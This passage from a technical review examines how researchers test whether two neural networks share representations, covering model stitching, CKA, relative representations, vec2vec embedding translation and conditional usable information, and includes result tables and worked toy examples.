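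Lenc and Vedaldi used AlexNet as the receiver. It misclassified 43% of ImageNet test images on its own, and more than 99% when they plugged in another network's layers without a stitching layer. The table gives the error with a stitching layer for three senders trained on different photographs.

| Stitched after | ImageNet sender | ImageNet and Places sender | Places sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
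| Layer 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| Layer 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| Layer 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| Layer 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Lenc and Vedaldi found that early layers were almost interchangeable between networks, even when the network supplying them had learned to recognise scenes instead of objects. Later layers were less interchangeable, which they attributed to those layers being more specific to a task.

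*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) found that a single linear map plus an offset could often stitch together networks with different starting weights without a significant drop in performance. Bansal and colleagues extended this to networks that differed in more than their starting weights. For example, they stitched ImageNet networks trained without labels into a network trained with labels, and the drop in performance stayed small at every layer. The first half of the layers from a network trained only to separate animals from objects could also replace those of a network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

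A sender trained on 25,000 images improved a receiver trained on 10,000. Wider senders also improved narrower receivers, but not the reverse. CKA is symmetric, so it cannot show this difference.

### Successful stitching with low CKA

Stitching and CKA can disagree about the same pair of networks. Bansal and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with labels and the other with SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses no labels. CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but stitching the networks together never lowered accuracy by more than 3 percentage points.

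In pair A of the two-bit example, the layers (3s, c) and (s, 3c) have a linear CKA of 0.22, but a stitching layer that divides the first unit by 3 and multiplies the second by 3 turns the first layer into the second exactly. Stitching can also ignore directions that the receiver does not need, whereas CKA counts them if their variance is high.

In the other direction, *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel alignment, the quantity CKA measures, to bound the error after stitching. Any such bound has to take the task into account, because in Pair B, CKA is 0.99, but no stitching layer could recover c from a layer that contains only s.

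### Successful stitching without shared structure

If the stitching layer is flexible enough, it can learn the task itself. Bansal and colleagues therefore kept it linear and, as a control, stitched in an untrained sender. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the stitching layer was not learning the whole task by itself.

This control does not rule out a trained sender that separates the classes using different features. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained a sender on patches of ten colours, which contained no shapes, and a receiver on greyscale handwritten digits. They then trained the stitching layer to pair each colour with a digit. At every layer they tried, the stitched network classified the colours with 100% accuracy, compared with the receiver's 99% on digits.

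Smith and colleagues also replaced the sender with random vectors arranged in one cluster per class. The table gives results for larger networks. "Stylised" images are ImageNet photographs with altered textures, which force a network to rely on shape.

| Sender → receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before the classifier | Accuracy to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clusters → ImageNet | 5% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
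| ImageNet, ten classes → birdsong | 15% | 25% | 76% | 88% | 78% |
| ImageNet → stylised | 58% | 62% | 70% | 74% | 60% |
| Stylised → ImageNet | 11% | 18% | 45% | 49% | 76% |

Smith and colleagues think stitching worked because the senders' representations were well clustered. Accuracy fell when they spread out the random clusters so that they overlapped more. A linear map can send ten cluster centres to any ten points, as long as the centres are linearly independent, so it can act as a lookup table that replaces each colour with activations the receiver classifies as a particular digit. The sender only has to supply the class, which is at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per input, or about 10 bits for a thousand classes, so successful stitching does not show whether the two layers share any other information.

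These experiments depart from the usual method because the stitching layer learned a different task from the receiver's. Smith and colleagues also ran a test that followed the usual method, using coloured digits in which each digit had its own background colour. A sender that had learned to classify by colour could replace the early layers of a receiver that had learned to classify by shape. On those images, colour and shape both identify the digit, so the two representations did share that information. Stitching could not show which feature each network used, the same problem that Landau and Keren raise for similarity scores. Testing the stitched network on digits with random colours would expose the difference.

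Other results suggest that a successful stitch may not recreate the receiver's usual representation. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that late layers of small ResNets could act as senders for much earlier layers of another network. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that stitching layers trained on the task can produce activations very unlike those the receiver normally gets. This kind of stitching also failed to identify layers in matching positions.

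That paper favours direct matching, which trains the stitching layer to reproduce the receiver's activations for the same input. This test is harder to pass with class information alone. If 60% of the variance in the receiver's layer lies within classes, a sender that supplies only the class can explain at most 40%. But direct matching also penalises differences that may not affect the receiver's output. Lenc and Vedaldi had found this trade-off when they trained maps to undo the effect of flipping an image. From the third layer upwards, maps trained on the task led to better classification but reproduced the activations less accurately.

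*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) proposes a forward and a backward check. The forward check tests whether the receiver can use the sender's representation. The backward check examines which inputs would produce the representation at the stitch. These could include the same digit in many colours for a network that classifies by shape, or many digits in the same colour for one that classifies by colour.

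A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because the representations may not contain the same information or training may not have found a suitable map. For stylised images, Smith and colleagues note that the sender performed poorly even on its own task, so its classes may not have been separate enough.

### Relative representations

Stitching requires training a new map for each pair of networks. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) avoids this by describing each input through its similarity to a fixed set of other inputs, called anchors. If a₁ to a_K are a network's activation vectors for K anchors, the relative representation of an input with activation vector x is

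r(x) = [cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, a_K)].

Researchers use the same anchors in both networks, train a decoder on one network's relative representations, and then apply it to the other's without further training ("zero-shot"). Rotating or rescaling a network's activation vectors does not change the cosines in its relative representations, so such differences between the networks do not affect the decoder. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), the method has worked between networks with different starting weights or architectures, and between languages when the anchors are translations of each other.

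Relative representations use the same kind of comparison as RSA, but the test is whether the result is usable. Pair A shows the difference, with (s, c) = (+1, +1) and (+1, −1) as the anchors.

| s | c | Relative representation in X | Relative representation in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (1, 0.8) | (1, −0.8) |
| +1 | −1 | (0.8, 1) | (−0.8, 1) |
| −1 | +1 | (−0.8, −1) | (0.8, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −0.8) | (−1, 0.8) |

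The two columns differ because the layers have different geometry. But if we match each vector from Y to the closest one from X, we pick the right input all four times, even though mutual kNN is 0.

The anchors are known correspondences, so the method assumes part of what a convergence study is meant to find. The 2022 paper concludes that the method uses a correspondence in meaning between two kinds of data "when present". The paper leaves open how the choice of anchors affects what the relative representations can express.

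Plausible output is not enough to show that two representations correspond. Smith and colleagues connected the first half of an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs its input) trained on pictures of clothing to the second half of one trained on handwritten digits. After they trained a stitching layer between the halves, pictures of clothing came out as recognisable digits. Retrieval is a better test because each input has one correct match.

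### Translating text embeddings without pairs

A text embedding is a vector that represents a passage of text. Researchers who have two models' embeddings of the same sentences can use supervised training to learn a translation from one model's vectors to the other's. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduced vec2vec, which learns the translation without paired embeddings.

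According to *mini-vec2vec* (2025), vec2vec is based on CycleGAN, a technique first used to translate between two collections of images. CycleGAN trains a translator in each direction with two main requirements: a separate network should be unable to tell translated examples from real ones, and translating an example there and back should return the original. In vec2vec, small adapters feed each model's embeddings into a shared translator, which maps them to a common space.

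The vec2vec researchers trained the system on text from Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset, and tested it on 65,536 texts in batches of 8,192. For each translated embedding, they ranked the texts in the batch by similarity and recorded the correct text's rank. The table gives results for one translation into the embedding space of the GTR model.

| Method | Average cosine with the correct embedding | Correct text ranked first | Average rank |
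|---|---|---|---|
| Naive baseline | −0.03 | 0% | 4,169 |
| Optimal transport baseline | 0.70 | 0% | 2,774 |
| vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% | 1.19 |

Random guessing would give an average rank of about 4,097. The optimal transport baseline, which matches the two sets of embeddings as distributions, has a cosine almost as high as vec2vec's but never ranks the right text first. A method can get a high average cosine by translating every text to roughly the centre of the target embeddings, but those translations would be useless for telling texts apart.

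A learned translator's success at matching texts between two models is stronger evidence of shared information than neighbour overlap. Matching requires much finer detail. If the models agreed only on which of 16 equally common topics a text belonged to, the translator could narrow 8,192 texts down to about 512 and would rank the right one first about 0.2% of the time. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, choosing correctly among 8,192 equally likely texts 99% of the time requires at least 12.8 of the 13 bits that identify a text. Any two networks that give every text a different vector also share 13 bits, but here the translator, a single learned map, can extract nearly all of them, including for texts it was not trained on.

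The second reason is that the system had to work out which embeddings belonged together from the shapes of the two sets, without any matched pairs to learn from, so those shapes must have a lot in common.

Translation from unpaired data fails when the distribution of embeddings is symmetric, because a wrong translation can then fit as well as the right one. Suppose both models represent two independent fair bits, s and c, as (3s, c), where each bit is +1 or −1. Flipping the sign of s leaves the set of four equally likely points unchanged, so unpaired data cannot show whether a translator has the sign right. If s were +1 80% of the time, the translator could get the sign right by matching the more crowded sides. The two models' texts must also come from similar distributions, since otherwise the shapes of their embedding distributions could differ even if the models were identical.

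The vec2vec figures above come from training and testing on the same dataset, and both models take text as input. Unpaired matching may not work as well between vision and language. Experiments on matching images to text without pairs have used restricted data, such as CIFAR-100 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, where identifying one of the 100 classes takes only 6.6 bits. Koepke and colleagues point out this restriction and argue that the results do not scale to realistic collections.

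A translator that is a flexible network can work even if the two models arrange the same information quite differently. *mini-vec2vec* hypothesises that a linear map is enough, which would mean that the models also share most of their linearly readable information. Because two separate collections of text contain no exact matches, its method averages several nearest neighbours to make each approximate pair. It then fits a linear map to the pairs and applies the map to all the data.

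Successful translation between two models' representations does not show why the models are alike or which features identify a text. Retrieval could rely on rare words and names rather than shared concepts, and it does not test whether the two models use these features in the same way.

### Conditional usable information

Almudévar and Ortega describe stitching, reconstruction and similarity scores in a common framework. In their notation, X is the input and Z₁ and Z₂ are two representations of it. The representations are equivalent if

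I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0,

so that someone who knows either one would learn nothing more about the input from the other. They call this representational similarity. Functional similarity replaces X with a particular task, Y, such as the class of an image. Representations that are equivalent for X are also equivalent for every task that depends only on X, but the reverse is not true.

With unlimited decoders, even untrained networks usually meet this definition, which is the same problem that ordinary mutual information has. Almudévar and Ortega therefore restrict the decoders to a chosen class V. Usable conditional entropy, H_V(Y|Z), is the lowest average loss that a decoder in V can achieve when predicting Y from Z. Conditional usable information is how much this loss falls when the decoder also has access to the second representation.

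**Stitching.** Let V contain the receiver's later layers, either alone or preceded by any allowed stitching layer. The information about the task that Z₂ adds to Z₁ is then

I_V(Z₂ → Y | Z₁) = max(0, stitched loss − receiver's original loss).

If the receiver's loss is 0.30 bits and the best stitched loss is 0.45 bits, the receiver's own layer provides 0.15 bits that these decoders cannot get from the sender. Stitching therefore measures a gap in usable information about one task, for one receiver. Both directions matter because an early layer can always replace a later one if the stitching layer can perform the computation between them, but a later layer may have lost information that the early one contains.

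Almudévar and Ortega also claim that, with unrestricted stitching layers and an optimal receiver, perfect stitching implies that Z₂ adds no information about Y to Z₁. This does not hold in general. Suppose Y is the majority value of three fair coin tosses, Z₁ is the first toss and Z₂ is the second. Each predicts Y with 75% accuracy, so either can replace the other without increasing the loss. But the two tosses are independent, so they share no information, and Z₂ adds 0.31 bits about Y to Z₁. Equal loss shows only that the two representations carry the same amount of information about the task. The claim does hold if both representations determine Y completely.

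**Reconstruction.** To measure representational similarity, Almudévar and Ortega ask how well a decoder can reconstruct Z₂ from Z₁. If the decoder's errors are modelled as Gaussian noise with a fixed variance, the score becomes the share of variance explained:

S(Z₁ → Z₂) = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of Z₂).

They compute it in both directions and keep the lower value. The next table applies this to the earlier examples. The last row compares the shape-and-colour network with the shape-and-parity network.

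| Example | Mutual information | Rotation only | Rotation and rescaling | Any linear map | Any function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 2 bits | 0.20 | 0.36 | 1 | 1 |
| Pair B | 1 bit | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shape and colour, shape and parity | 2 bits | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |

Allowing a larger class of decoders can change the ranking of pairs as well as raise their scores. Pair B ranks as the most similar when decoders are limited to rotations, but Pair A does when any linear map is allowed. Both 2-bit pairs rank above the 1-bit pair only when decoders are unrestricted. Even then, Pair B scores 0.90 despite losing one of its two bits, because the lost bit has low variance.

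Almudévar and Ortega tested these relationships on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained vision networks. For fully connected networks, they compared standard similarity scores with reconstruction by rotation and rescaling. CKA and RSA matched it closely, with R² values of 0.937 and 0.912. SVCCA matched it less well, at 0.650, which they attribute to the way it discards low-variance directions. CKA is therefore a good proxy for what a rigid decoder can reconstruct in these networks. This is much narrower than shared information, as the first column of scores for Pair A and the third row of the table suggest.

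The experiments also confirmed that stitching accuracy can depend on direction. It was about the same both ways for many pairs of layers but differed greatly for others. On CIFAR-100, representations were almost always more interchangeable for sorting images into 20 broad categories than into the original 100 classes. Two networks' representations can thus be interchangeable for a coarse task even when the networks have discarded different details.

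When the reconstruction score was close to 1, stitching almost always kept at least 95% of the receiver's accuracy, but it also often succeeded when the score was low. Koepke and colleagues cite 2025 work by Kumar and colleagues in which networks behaved alike despite misaligned representations. Functional agreement is therefore poor evidence that two networks represent an input in the same way, although it can be good evidence that both contain the information a task requires.

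Almudévar and Ortega tested only vision networks trained with labels. They compared convolutional networks only with other convolutional networks, and fully connected networks only with other fully connected networks. They did not test transformers or language models, so it is not known whether CKA is as good a proxy in the comparisons used to support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.
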